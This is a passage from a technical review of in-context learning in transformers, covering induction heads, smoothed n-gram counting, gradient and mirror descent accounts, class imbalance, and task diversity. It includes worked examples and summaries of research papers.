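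### Counting with softmax attention

Softmax attention can divide $C_{ab}$ by $n_b$ in a single layer. Suppose an earlier layer has bound the tokens, so that each position also stores the token before it. The next layer gives a score of $\beta$ to every position whose stored token matches the current one, and zero to the rest. As $\beta$ grows, this layer becomes an induction head that attends evenly to all $n_b$ matches, and the average of the tokens at those positions is exactly $C_{ab}/n_b$.

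On continuous sequences, induction and regression made different predictions because regression could extrapolate from inputs that were similar but not identical to the current one. One-hot inputs are either identical or orthogonal, so what followed token B does not help predict what follows a different token A. The two methods therefore make the same predictions on discrete tokens.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer softmax transformers without feed-forward layers to predict every next token in Markov chains with two or three symbols. Each sequence had a new transition table, drawn so that the add-one formula was close to optimal. The trained networks came close to the lowest possible loss. Their first layer attended to the previous token, and their second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences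 of the current one. One-layer networks did not reach this solution.

During training, the networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the overall frequency of each symbol in the context, and later switched quite suddenly to transition frequencies. For A B A A B A, the second strategy would give A a probability of about 2/3 whatever the current token was. This strategy seems to have slowed learning, because the networks learned the transition solution much faster when Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that overall frequencies carried no information.

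Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with linear attention. With suitable weights, its output for symbol $a$ is the raw count $C_{ab}$. They describe this as counting, and it is also the same as one gradient step from zero, apart from the step size.

Most convergence proofs for sequence models assume that each token already contains an input and its target. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a transformer can learn in training which input goes with which target. In the paper's sequences, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The positions of the parents are the same in every sequence, but each sequence has its own transition table. In a Markov chain, the parent is the previous token. In a few-shot prompt with inputs and labels in separate tokens, each label's parent is its input,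 and the inputs have no parents.

The proof concerns a simplified two-layer softmax network. At the start of training, the gradient on the first layer's attention scores measures how much information each earlier position carries about the current token. No earlier token carries more than the parent, because anything further back influences the current token only through the parent. The parent's score therefore grows fastest, until the first layer copies almost only the parent. The second layer then learns to match tokens and average their successors.

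This explains why training on sequences and training on few-shot prompts lead to different pairings, but the proof simplifies the problem by fixing most of the weights, training the two layers one after the other, and measuring the loss only on the last prediction. The guarantee still extends to transition tables very different from those in training, provided that no transition is too rare. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) treats a smaller problem, with one attention layer and pairs of binary states. After a change of variables, the training loss is strictly convex, and the paper gives its single minimum in closed form.

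### Smoothing the counts

Raw frequencies work badly when data are scarce, because they give zero probability to any transition that has not yet occurred. The problem gets worse when the next token depends on several earlier ones, since most combinations are rare. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that the induction circuit can correct for this in two ways. (An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens.)

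A transformer can count partial matches. If the next token depends on the last two, two heads in the first layer can copy both into each position. The second layer then compares the current pair with every earlier pair and adds $\beta$ to the score for each token that matches. With $e^\beta = 5$, an exact match has a weight of 25, a match on one token 5, and a pair with no match 1. The prediction therefore depends mostly on exact matches when there are enough of them, and more on partial matches otherwise.

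The same idea works when only the current token matters. In A B A A B A, with $e^\beta = 5$, the probability of A after A is

$$\frac{5\times1 + 2}{5\times3+2} = \frac{7}{17} \approx 0.41,$$

where the 2 comes from the two times that A followed B. This is much closer to the Bayesian value of 0.4 than the raw frequency of 0.33 is.

The result resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, an older language-modelling method that mixes frequency tables for contexts of different lengths. The classical method uses fixed mixing weights, whereas the weights in the attention circuit depend on how many matches the sequence contains. D'Angelo and colleagues derived an approximate value of $\beta$ that has the same average effect as adding a constant to each count. With five symbols and two-token contexts, matching the effect of adding one requires an $e^\beta$ of about 8 for a sequence of 64 tokens and about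 83 for a sequence of 1,000. Longer sequences contain more exact matches, so the network can rely on them more heavily.

The other way uses the start token that many models place before the text. If the second layer gives this token a fixed amount of attention, and the token contributes equally to every symbol, it adds the same number to each count and, in regression terms, supplies the ridge penalty. With exact matching and the right amount of attention, the circuit computes the add-one formula exactly.

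D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with five symbols and two-token contexts, measuring the loss only on the last token. When each context had its own independent next-token distribution, adding one to each next-token count was optimal. Networks with a start token came close to this optimum by attending to that token, and networks without one used partial matches instead. In another task, where contexts ending in the same token had similar next-token distributions, the trained networks outperformed every version of add-a-constant smoothing tested. A hand-built circuit with two trained numbers, one $\beta$ for each position, did as well as the networks.

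In that task, the trained networks gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the token before it. This makes sense because contexts with the same most recent token tended to have more similar distributions than contexts that shared only the older token. Standard transformers with feed-forward layers showed the same attention patterns.

Another complication is that the number of relevant past tokens may vary within a sequence. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi note in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning...* that the optimal predictor for such sequences comes from context-tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm. Single-layer transformers failed to learn the task.

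### Gradient descent on categories

In a frequency table, every symbol is unrelated to every other. Language models instead represent each token by a learned vector, called an embedding, and similar tokens can have similar embeddings. *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data* (Wang, Convertino and colleagues, 2025) extended the gradient-descent account to labels with embeddings.

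Each category $c$ has an embedding $w_c$, which stays fixed after training. An unknown function $f$, which is different in every prompt, turns an input $x$ into a vector, and the probability of category $c$ is

$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top f(x))}.$$

The network has to estimate $f$ from $N$ examples. Functional gradient descent does this by updating the values of the function directly, without storing its parameters. One step on the logarithmic loss is

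$$f(x_j) \leftarrow f(x_j) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big(w_{y_i} - \bar w_i\big)\,\kappa(x_i,x_j), \qquad \bar w_i = \sum_c p(c\mid x_i)\,w_c .$$

The bracketed term is the embedding of the observed category minus the average embedding under the current estimate. The kernel $\kappa$ is the attention weight, so each example moves the function towards its own category at nearby inputs.

*Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (2023) studies real-valued labels. In that setting, the expected label is $f(x_i)$, and each repeated self-attention layer performs another gradient descent step, as in few-shot linear regression. When the labels are categories, the expected embedding $\bar w_i$ is a nonlinear function of $f(x_i)$, so the transformer has to recalculate it after each step.

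Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a cross-attention layer that takes its query from the current estimate $f(x_i)$ and its keys and values from the table of embeddings. Softmax attention over the table then computes $\bar w_i$ exactly. Each block of their network takes one full step. One attention head updates $f$, another erases the old $\bar w_i$, and the cross-attention layer writes the new one.

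In the sequence A B A A B A, we can treat each token as a label and the token before it as the input. If we use one-hot embeddings and dot products for $\kappa$, start from zero and set $\alpha/N = 1/5$, the first step gives $f = (-0.1, 0.1)$ after A, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.55 for B. After B, the probability of A is 0.60. The outputs are now proper probabilities, but one step has barely moved them from one half. Further steps would move the first probability towards 2/3 and the second towards 1.

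Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights that implement this algorithm are a stationary point of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. They think this suggests that training will converge to gradient descent. A loss can have many stationary points, so the theorem alone does not establish this, and the experiments matter more.

In the main synthetic experiment, each prompt had 10 examples, drawn from 25 categories with five-dimensional embeddings. Wang and colleagues compared freely trained networks with networks whose weights they restricted to the gradient-descent form. With one layer, the two performed about equally well given enough training prompts. With two blocks, their performance also converged, but the free network needed more than 25,000 prompts and the restricted one fewer than 5,000. They also inspected the weights of a free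 one-layer network in a smaller experiment with two-dimensional inputs. The queries and keys used only the inputs, the values used only the embeddings, and the important matrix products were close to multiples of the identity, as the construction requires.

Their experiments on real data are weaker evidence of what training finds, because the gradient-descent models had restricted weights. One set of models learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with 900 classes for training and 100 others for testing. Each prompt contained ten images from each of five classes. With two or three blocks, the network nearly matched a linear classifier fitted from scratch to each prompt, so the algorithm works well on realistic inputs.

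For the language experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one-layer models on children's stories and had GPT-4o grade the endings the models wrote. The gradient-descent model scored somewhat lower than an ordinary one-layer transformer, but about the same once it had a feed-forward layer. The gradient-descent model had about 8,000 attention weights, compared with 6 million in the transformer, although each model also had about 26 million weights in its embedding table.

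However, the inputs $x_i$ in this model were positions, not tokens, so the attention weights were the same for every story. The model could give more weight to recent words, but it could not look up what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The similar scores suggest that ending a simple story requires little in-context learning, at least at the quality a one-layer model can reach.

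### Inferring which earlier tokens matter

Counting transitions is not enough if the network does not know which earlier token influenced the next one. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied such a case. To generate each token, they randomly chose one of the last $m$ positions and applied a transition table $\pi$ to the token there. The probability of the next token is

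$$p(y_t\mid\text{past}) = \sum_{g=1}^m \lambda_g\,\pi(y_{t-g},y_t),$$

where $\lambda_g$ is the probability of looking back $g$ positions. The table $\pi$ was the same for all sequences, so a network could store it in its weights. The probabilities $\lambda_g$ were new in every sequence, and the network had to infer them from the context.

The data never reveal which position produced a token, but some positions are more plausible than others. If all of them are equally likely beforehand, the probability that position $g$ back produced $y_k$ is

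$$\gamma_k(g) = \pi(y_{k-g},y_k)\,\Big/\,\sum_{j=1}^m\pi(y_{k-j},y_k) .$$

Statisticians call this the responsibility of $g$. Adding up the responsibilities and multiplying by $m$ gives the gradient of the sequence's log-probability at $\lambda_g = 1/m$.

An ordinary gradient step could make some $\lambda_g$ negative. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying each probability by the exponential of its gradient and then rescaling them all to sum to one. One step from equal probabilities gives

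$$\hat\lambda_g = \frac{\exp\big(\eta m\sum_k\gamma_k(g)\big)}{\sum_{h}\exp\big(\eta m\sum_k\gamma_k(h)\big)},$$

which is a softmax and therefore suits attention well.

D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer transformer that takes this step exactly in the limit of large attention scores. The first layer uses the logarithm of $\pi$ as its attention score, so a softmax over the last $m$ positions gives attention weights equal to the responsibilities. It stores the responsibility for each distance in a separate slot. The second layer averages these slots over the sequence. The third layer multiplies the averages by a learned constant and uses the results as its scores for the last $m$ tokens. Its attention weights are the estimates $\hat\lambda_g$, and the output matrix applies $\pi$ to the attended tokens to give the next-token probabilities.

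For a numerical example, let $m = 2$ and suppose that $\pi$ repeats the chosen token with probability 0.9 and switches to the other symbol with probability 0.1. In the sequence A B A, the last A probably came from the A two places back, so the responsibilities are 0.1 for one place back and 0.9 for two. With a step size of 1/3, mirror descent raises the probability of looking two places back from 0.5 to 0.63. The token two places before the next one is B, and the forecast for B is

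$$0.63\times0.9 + 0.37\times0.1 \approx 0.60 .$$

The Bayesian forecast, which averages over all values of $\lambda$, is 0.61. This close agreement illustrates the paper's theorem that a mirror-descent step with step size $1/(m+1)$ agrees with the Bayesian estimate to first order when the evidence is weak.

The two forecasts diverge with more evidence. After A B A B A B, the same step size gives the next A a probability of 0.82, whereas the Bayesian forecast is 0.75. Running mirror descent to convergence would widen the gap, because it leads to the single most likely $\lambda$ and a forecast of 0.9. Stopping early acts as regularisation, as it did in noisy regression. The step size also has to fall as the sequence gets longer, and the construction does this by averaging the responsibilities instead of adding them.

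Trained networks closely resembled the construction. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer transformers on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens, with five symbols and $m$ between 3 and 5. The networks' errors followed those of one mirror-descent step, which were close to the Bayesian error on short sequences and higher on long ones. D'Angelo and Flammarion had tuned the step size for each length to approach the Bayesian estimate, not to imitate the networks. The networks' attention patterns also matched the construction, and their first-layer weights contained a close approximation to $\pi$. Five-layer networks performed about as well as two mirror-descent steps.

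The training objective was unusual, however. Language models put their outputs through a softmax and train on the logarithmic loss. The construction's outputs are already probabilities, and a softmax would distort them, turning 0.9 and 0.1, for example, into 0.69 and 0.31. D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore removed the output softmax and trained on the squared difference from the one-hot target, which is smallest on average when the outputs equal the true probabilities. They note that a feed-forward layer could learn to take logarithms to undo the softmax, but this would make the network harder to interpret.

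They also measured the loss only at the last position, because the construction uses one learned step-size constant for all positions, and training on every position would make that constant a compromise between them. The experiments therefore show that attention layers can learn a mirror-descent step from data, but leave open whether standard next-token training would produce one.

### When calling it optimisation adds a prediction

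If the next token depends only on the current one, and softmax attention picks out exact matches, calling the network an optimiser adds no testable claim to saying that it counts. The output minimises squared error, but the network computes it by averaging, without using a gradient or improving an estimate step by step.

The accounts differ if the optimisation is incomplete. After $k$ gradient steps from zero, the estimates for token $b$ are the correct frequencies multiplied by

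$$1-(1-\eta n_b)^k .$$

With $\eta = 1/5$ and two steps, this factor is 0.84 for a token with three successors and 0.64 for one with two. Pure counting gives a factor of one in both cases, and smoothed counting pulls the estimates towards equal probabilities rather than towards zero. Varying how often a token occurs, while keeping its transition frequencies the same, would therefore help distinguish the mechanisms.

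An artificial input could also distinguish a linear model fitted by least squares from a softmax matching head. Suppose we replace the last token of A B A A B A with a vector halfway between A and B, leaving the earlier pairs unchanged. The linear model would average its predictions for the two tokens and give A a probability of $(1/3 + 1)/2 \approx 0.67$. The softmax head would weight all five earlier pairs equally and give A its overall frequency among the successors, 3/5.

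Von Oswald and colleagues' construction handles dependence on several past observations by stacking them into one vector and fitting a linear model. On one-hot tokens, such a model adds up a separate contribution from each position, so it can't represent a rule such as "A if the last two tokens are the same, B if they differ", although a table with a row for every pair can. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with three heads per layer on chains where each pair of tokens had its own random next-token distribution. The networks came close to the lowest possible loss, so they must have been doing something other than linear regression on stacked tokens.

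The least-squares description would work if every pair had its own one-hot vector, but it would then be equivalent to counting pairs. Functional gradient descent would also work if its similarity measure gave enough weight to joint matches. In either case, the choice of features or similarity measure explains the network's success, and calling the network an "optimiser" does not specify that choice. The counting account has yielded more specific predictions here, including the effect of the start token and the use of partial matches.

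The optimisation account is more useful when the influences are unknown, as in D'Angelo and Flammarion's task. Describing the responsibilities as fractional counts would not determine how to turn them into estimates. Expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for such problems, would use the average responsibilities directly. After A B A, one step of it would give B a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for mirror descent. The mirror-descent account therefore makes definite predictions about the output and about what each layer should contain, and the results from the three-layer networks support both. The only evidence from the five-layer networks is a similar error, and D'Angelo and Flammarion do not claim that these networks take two steps.

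## Class imbalance

Many of the experiments so far gave every class the same frequency, but real data are rarely so even. "Class imbalance" can mean three things. Some classes may be rare across the whole training set, which affects whether a network learns to use its context or memorises the answers. Some inputs may be rare, which mostly affects how quickly the network learns to handle them. Or one label may dominate a prompt, which changes what a trained network outputs.

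### Rare classes and memorisation

If each class keeps the same label throughout training, a network can store the labels in its weights and ignore the context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested when a 12-layer softmax transformer would do this. They used Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image. The loss measured only the error on the query's label.

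In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. A second character also appeared three times, to stop the network from simply choosing the most common label. In the remaining sequences the characters were random, and the context rarely contained the answer.

After training, Chan and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they took two characters absent from the training data, gave the network four examples of each and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random. To test in-weight learning, they asked for the label of a training character that did not appear in the context.

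In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of classes. When 90 per cent of sequences were bursty, increasing the number of equally common classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weight learning. Rotating and flipping the characters to make 12,800 classes strengthened both effects. However, some characters look the same after a flip, so a single image could have several labels. Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the in-context test.

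Chan and colleagues then drew the classes from a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank $r$ has probability proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, all 12,800 classes were equally common and the network learned only from context. As $\alpha$ increased, it memorised the ten most common classes but became worse at learning from context. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, it did both well. It did not memorise the rarer classes at any value of $\alpha$.

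The shape of the distribution helps to explain this. At $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common classes account for about 29 per cent of draws, so they appear often enough for the network to memorise them, but most draws still come from rarer classes. At $\alpha = 2$, the top ten account for 94 per cent, so the network gains little from using the context. In-context learning was strongest when all classes were equally frequent, so imbalance itself did not produce it. Imbalance allowed memorisation to develop alongside in-context learning, as long as enough of the data came from classes too rare to memorise.

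### Why the circuit forms suddenly

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced these effects in a much smaller network with two single-head attention layers followed by a three-layer classifier. The items were noisy copies of random class vectors, and each prompt contained eight labelled items and a target. The main comparisons used 1,024 classes that shared 32 labels.

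Reddy explains the results as a race between memorising classes and learning a solution that works for any class. The network memorises common classes quickly, but errors on rare classes keep pushing it towards the general solution. Once it finds that solution, the loss is close to zero on every class and memorisation stops. This would explain why the networks in both studies did not memorise the rare classes.

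The general solution was an induction head. Reddy studied how it forms by adding sequences with new classes, which the network could not have memorised. Accuracy on these rose slowly while the network learned to guess one of the eight labels in the context, then jumped to almost 100 per cent. The induction head's two parts, previous-token attention and matching, appeared together at the jump. A model with only two attention parameters, one for each part, reproduced all the effects of the data distribution.

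A simplified loss with three trainable numbers shows where the jump comes from. Let $p$ be the first layer's preference for the previous token, $m$ the strength of matching in the second layer, and $c$ the strength of the classifier's response to the label it receives. For $N$ examples and $M$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\big),$$

$$z = c\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p+N} .$$

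All three numbers start at zero. Changing $m$ has no effect on the loss until $c$ has grown, and changing $p$ has no effect until both $c$ and $m$ have. Training therefore has to start with $c$, which teaches the classifier to prefer labels that occur in the context. For $N = 8$ and $M = 32$, this lowers the loss from $\log 32 \approx 3.47$ towards $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, but the initial slope is only

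$$\frac{M-N}{M(2N+1)} = \frac{24}{544} \approx 0.044 .$$

Once $c$ is large enough, $m$ and $p$ grow quickly because each makes the other more useful. If every label appears in every prompt ($M = N$), the initial slope for $c$ is also zero. In that case, the full network no longer learned the circuit reliably, as the formula predicts.

These experiments compare learning from context with memorisation, but they do not test whether the in-context learning is gradient descent. An induction head, a vote weighted by similarity or a linear classifier fitted to the prompt could each have succeeded on Chan and colleagues' new characters. Memorisation should still compete with an internal optimiser, because a network that already predicts well from its weights has little error left for any in-context method to remove. Von Oswald and colleagues' control, in which all sequences shared one matrix, is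 an extreme case of this.

### How much gradient memorisation leaves

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much memorisation slows the formation of an induction head. Its two-layer softmax network has no feed-forward layers and must recall a token's partner from pairs in the context. A fraction $f_r$ of tokens are rare, each occurring in at most one training sequence. Each of the others has a usual partner that the network can memorise, but in a fraction $f_v$ of cases the context pairs it with a different one.

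Once the network has memorised the usual partners, the average gradient that builds the induction head is multiplied by

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v .$$

The gradient that forms the induction head is multiplied by the share of the data on which memory fails. If 10 per cent of tokens are rare and 10 per cent of the others have an unusual partner, this share is $0.1 + 0.9\times0.1 = 0.19$. The gradient therefore falls by about four fifths, and the induction head still forms, but later. Burstiness increases the gradient, making it about $b$ times as large if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context. Both results are approximations that assume perpendicular token vectors and fixed value matrices.

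*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that the training time needed for in-context recall of pairs grew as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79 and the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplies this time by about 1.7, so rarity alone does not make the circuit form sooner. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, extra classes probably favoured the use of context because they slowed memorisation even more.

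### Rare inputs

Some inputs can be much more common than others even when the network has no labels to memorise. Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023) studied this case in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, using few-shot regression with one softmax attention layer. Each input is one of $K$ perpendicular unit vectors, which they call features. A new random linear rule in each prompt gives every feature an independent label with mean zero and variance one. One feature makes up a fixed share of the inputs, and each of the others makes up a share of order $1/K$.

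The layer outputs an average of the labels in the prompt, and training adjusts only the matrix that compares queries with keys. Let $a_m$ be the total attention on copies of feature $m$. For a query with feature $k$, the average squared error is

$$(1-a_k)^2 + \sum_{m\ne k}a_m^2 .$$

Suppose one feature accounts for half of the inputs and 50 others for 1 per cent each. All attention scores start at zero, so attention is initially proportional to frequency. The error is then about 0.26 for the dominant feature and 1.24 for a rare one. On rare features, the layer therefore starts out worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1, because half of its attention goes to an unrelated label.

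Training on the dominant feature only has to increase attention that is already substantial. Huang and colleagues proved that its error approaches zero in a single phase, while each rare feature goes through four:

1. The rare query's score for the dominant feature falls, which removes the misplaced attention.
2. This fall slows down, and the query's score for its own feature becomes the faster of the two to change.
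3. The score for its own feature grows rapidly, until matching examples receive a substantial share of the attention.
4. Nearly all the attention moves to matching examples, and the error approaches zero.

The numerical example shows why the order changes. At the start, the rare query's score for the dominant feature falls about ten times as fast as its score for its own feature rises. Once the score for the dominant feature has fallen by 2, that feature receives only 12 per cent of the attention. The score for the query's own feature then rises at a rate of 0.00018, while the score for the dominant feature falls more slowly, at 0.00013.

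Rare features take much longer to learn than the dominant one, but both end with near-zero error. Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the training time for rare features has the same order in $K$ as their bound for $K$ equally common features, so they do not prove that the dominant feature makes rare features slower to learn than they would be in balanced data.

The final layer looks up matching examples and averages their labels, so its prediction no longer depends on how often a feature occurs, whereas the output of a single gradient step scales with the frequency of the input, as it did for one-hot tokens. Huang and colleagues' guarantee requires prompts long enough to contain many copies of every feature, so it does not cover a rare query that has no match in the prompt.

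Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, measured the effect of rare inputs on training time for a transformer trained to predict every next token. Each sequence contains a list of candidate rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of a small set of inputs, then examples generated by one of the rules, then the name of that rule. Training converged in about 384 epochs when all inputs were equally common, and in around 700 when half of the inputs were four times as common as the other half. Both figures are averages of four runs.

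The slowdown may come partly from prompts that contain less information. With six inputs and ten examples, a prompt has a 16 per cent chance of missing a particular input if all are equally common, but a 50 per cent chance of missing a particular rare input at a ratio of 4. A prompt with a missing input is less likely to distinguish between the candidate rules. Lin and colleagues varied only the frequency of inputs, so the experiment does not show what happens when one label dominates.

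### When one label dominates the prompt

He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, analysed prompts with unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one for each label. In training, the expected share of positive examples varies from prompt to prompt, with every value between zero and one equally likely. The theory assumes that the trained model makes the Bayesian prediction, which multiplies the odds of a positive label by

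$$\frac{n_+ + 1}{n_- + 1},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. This is the add-one formula for counting tokens again, now combined with the evidence from the query's input.

If two one-dimensional clouds are centred at 1 and −1, each with variance 1, and the model already knows the centres, then 18 positive and two negative examples multiply the odds of the positive class by 19/3 and move the boundary between the classes from 0 to −0.92.

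| Accuracy | 10 positive, 10 negative | 18 positive, 2 negative |
|---|---|---|
| On positive queries | 84% | 97% |
| On negative queries | 84% | 53% |
| Overall, if half of queries are positive | 84% | 75% |
| Overall, if 90% of queries are positive | 84% | 93% |

Whether class imbalance does harm depends on the queries. If they come from the same mixture as the examples, favouring the majority is correct. A proof by He and colleagues shows that accuracy on a class approaches zero as its share of the prompt approaches zero, even if the number of its examples keeps growing. In simulations with a GPT-2-style transformer trained to predict every label in the prompt, increasing the share of positive examples raised accuracy on positive queries to 100 per cent and lowered accuracy on negative queries.

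An internal optimiser might respond differently. If a network fits a logistic regression with an intercept (a constant added to every score), the first gradient step from zero changes the intercept by $\eta(n_+-n_-)/2$, which is $8\eta$ for the prompt with 18 positive examples. A prompt ten times as long with the same proportions would change it by $80\eta$, but the corresponding Bayesian term, the logarithm of the odds factor, would rise only from 1.85 to 2.15. Averaging the gradient over examples would make the change $0.4\eta$ for both prompts. Varying the length and the proportions separately could therefore help identify the network's algorithm.

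He and colleagues did not make this comparison, and Lin and colleagues did not compare their network with an explicit optimiser either. Their results show that imbalance affects networks trained on more than the final label, but not how it affects a gradient-based algorithm learned from sequences.

The way training prompts are built can even reverse the effect. He and colleagues trained another model on prompts in which exactly half of the labels, including the query's, were positive, so the earlier labels determined the last one. For example, if the earlier labels were ten positives and nine negatives, the last had to be negative. When the researchers then labelled every example in a test prompt positive, the model mostly predicted negative, even for queries from the positive class. Nothing in those examples would lead a classifier fitted to them to predict negative. The model had learned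 to use the label counts to predict whichever label would restore the balance.

### Why studies of lopsided prompts disagree

In *IM-Context*, Nejjar, Ahmed and Fink (2024) found that adding examples to the prompt can worsen predictions for rare labels. They studied regression problems such as estimating age from a photograph, where some ranges of the label have few training examples. Their models had already learned in-context regression, and each prompt contained the training examples most similar to the query.

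To explain the result, they assumed that the model does at least as well as averaging the labels of its $k$ examples. If $y$ is the true value, $\bar y_k$ the average label and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, this bounds the error, apart from unavoidable noise, by

$$(y-\bar y_k)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

More examples reduce the second term. But a rare label has few close matches, so additional examples soon come from more common label ranges and increase the first term. Suppose the noise variance is 25, the first five examples have the right label on average, and the rest have labels 20 too low. The bound is then 25 with one example, 5 with five and 102.5 with ten. Common labels have many good matches, so the first term stays small.

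This argument does not depend on gradient descent, but Nejjar and colleagues assume that, for very long contexts, attention imitates gradient descent on squared error. They infer that predictions will follow the label distribution of the examples. Their test data weight all label ranges equally, so a model that correctly learns the training distribution will still underestimate how often rare labels occur. To reduce this bias, they also retrieve examples from a second dataset in which rare labels are overrepresented.

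Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in a study of language models, *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*. They gave three models 16 examples from each of six text classification tasks and varied the balance of labels. At the highest imbalance, a two-class prompt had about one example of one label for every 15 of the other. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples, updating their weights. The table shows average macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights all classes equally.

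| Model | In context, low imbalance | In context, high imbalance | Fine-tuned, low imbalance | Fine-tuned, high imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 37.4 | 34.0 | 50.5 | 34.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 40.4 | 37.9 | 48.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-J | 50.6 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 35.3 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that label imbalance matters little to in-context learning. It clearly did less damage than in fine-tuning, but the models scored near chance on the two-class tasks even with balanced prompts, so their scores had little room to fall. The three models averaged between 41 and 53 on these tasks, whereas on two equally common classes random guessing scores about 50 and always giving the same answer scores about 33. The scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of 6 to 19 points in the six-task averages, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

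He and colleagues did find an effect in language models. They gave Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B 50 examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences that Wang and colleagues also used, and reported accuracy for each class. As the share of positive examples increased, accuracy rose on positive sentences and fell on negative ones. Averaging over classes partly hides such a shift. In the two-cloud example, accuracy on the minority class falls by 31 points, but macro-F1 by only ten.

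Nejjar and colleagues added examples that were less and less relevant to a rare query, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and changed only the proportions of the labels. A language model may have learned in training what "positive" and "negative" mean, so it could classify a sentence without learning the distinction from the prompt. A model estimating an unfamiliar numerical relationship depends much more on its examples, so a small effect on sentiment classification does not imply that an internal regression procedure would be equally robust.

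## Memorised tasks and general learning algorithms

Most of the regression experiments so far used a new rule for every sequence, so no network could store the rules. If every training sequence instead comes from one of $M$ fixed rules, or tasks, a network can store the tasks in its weights and use the context only to identify which one produced the sequence. Alternatively, it can run a procedure, such as ridge regression, that also fits tasks that were not in its training data. $M$ is the task diversity of the training data. Von Oswald and colleagues' control, in which all sequences shared one matrix, had a task diversity of one.

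### Two predictors for linear regression

Suppose that $y_j = w^\top x_j$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that $w$ is equally likely to be any of the stored vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$. The best prediction after $n$ examples uses the average

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^n (y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^n (y_j - w^{(l)\top}x_j)^2\big)}\; w^{(i)} .$$

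The exponent contains the squared error of each stored task on the examples, so tasks that fit badly get almost no weight. If $w$ can instead be any vector with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the best prediction is ridge regression,

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^n x_jx_j^\top + \sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{j=1}^n y_jx_j ,$$

which uses no information about the stored tasks.

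In a one-dimensional example, the stored tasks are 1 and −1 and the noise variance is 0.25. Every input is 1, and for simplicity the noise drawn for each label is 0. The table gives the two estimates of $w$ for a stored task and a new one.

| True $w$ | Examples | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stored) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| 1 (stored) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| 0.4 (new) | 1 | 0.922 | 0.32 |
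| 0.4 (new) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.390 |

The memorising predictor is nearly right after one example from the stored task. On the new task, more examples make it more certain of the wrong answer, while ridge regression approaches the right one. Testing a network on new tasks therefore shows which of the two predictors it resembles. Since training includes only stored tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss for any finite $M$, and we might expect a large enough network to converge to it.

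### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found otherwise in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained an eight-layer softmax transformer on prompts of 16 examples, with eight-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.25, and measured the error on every label. They varied the number of tasks and compared the network's predictions with both formulas.

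When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it began to beat that predictor on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than memorisation would have given. With 32,768 training tasks, it did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including ones halfway between two training tasks.

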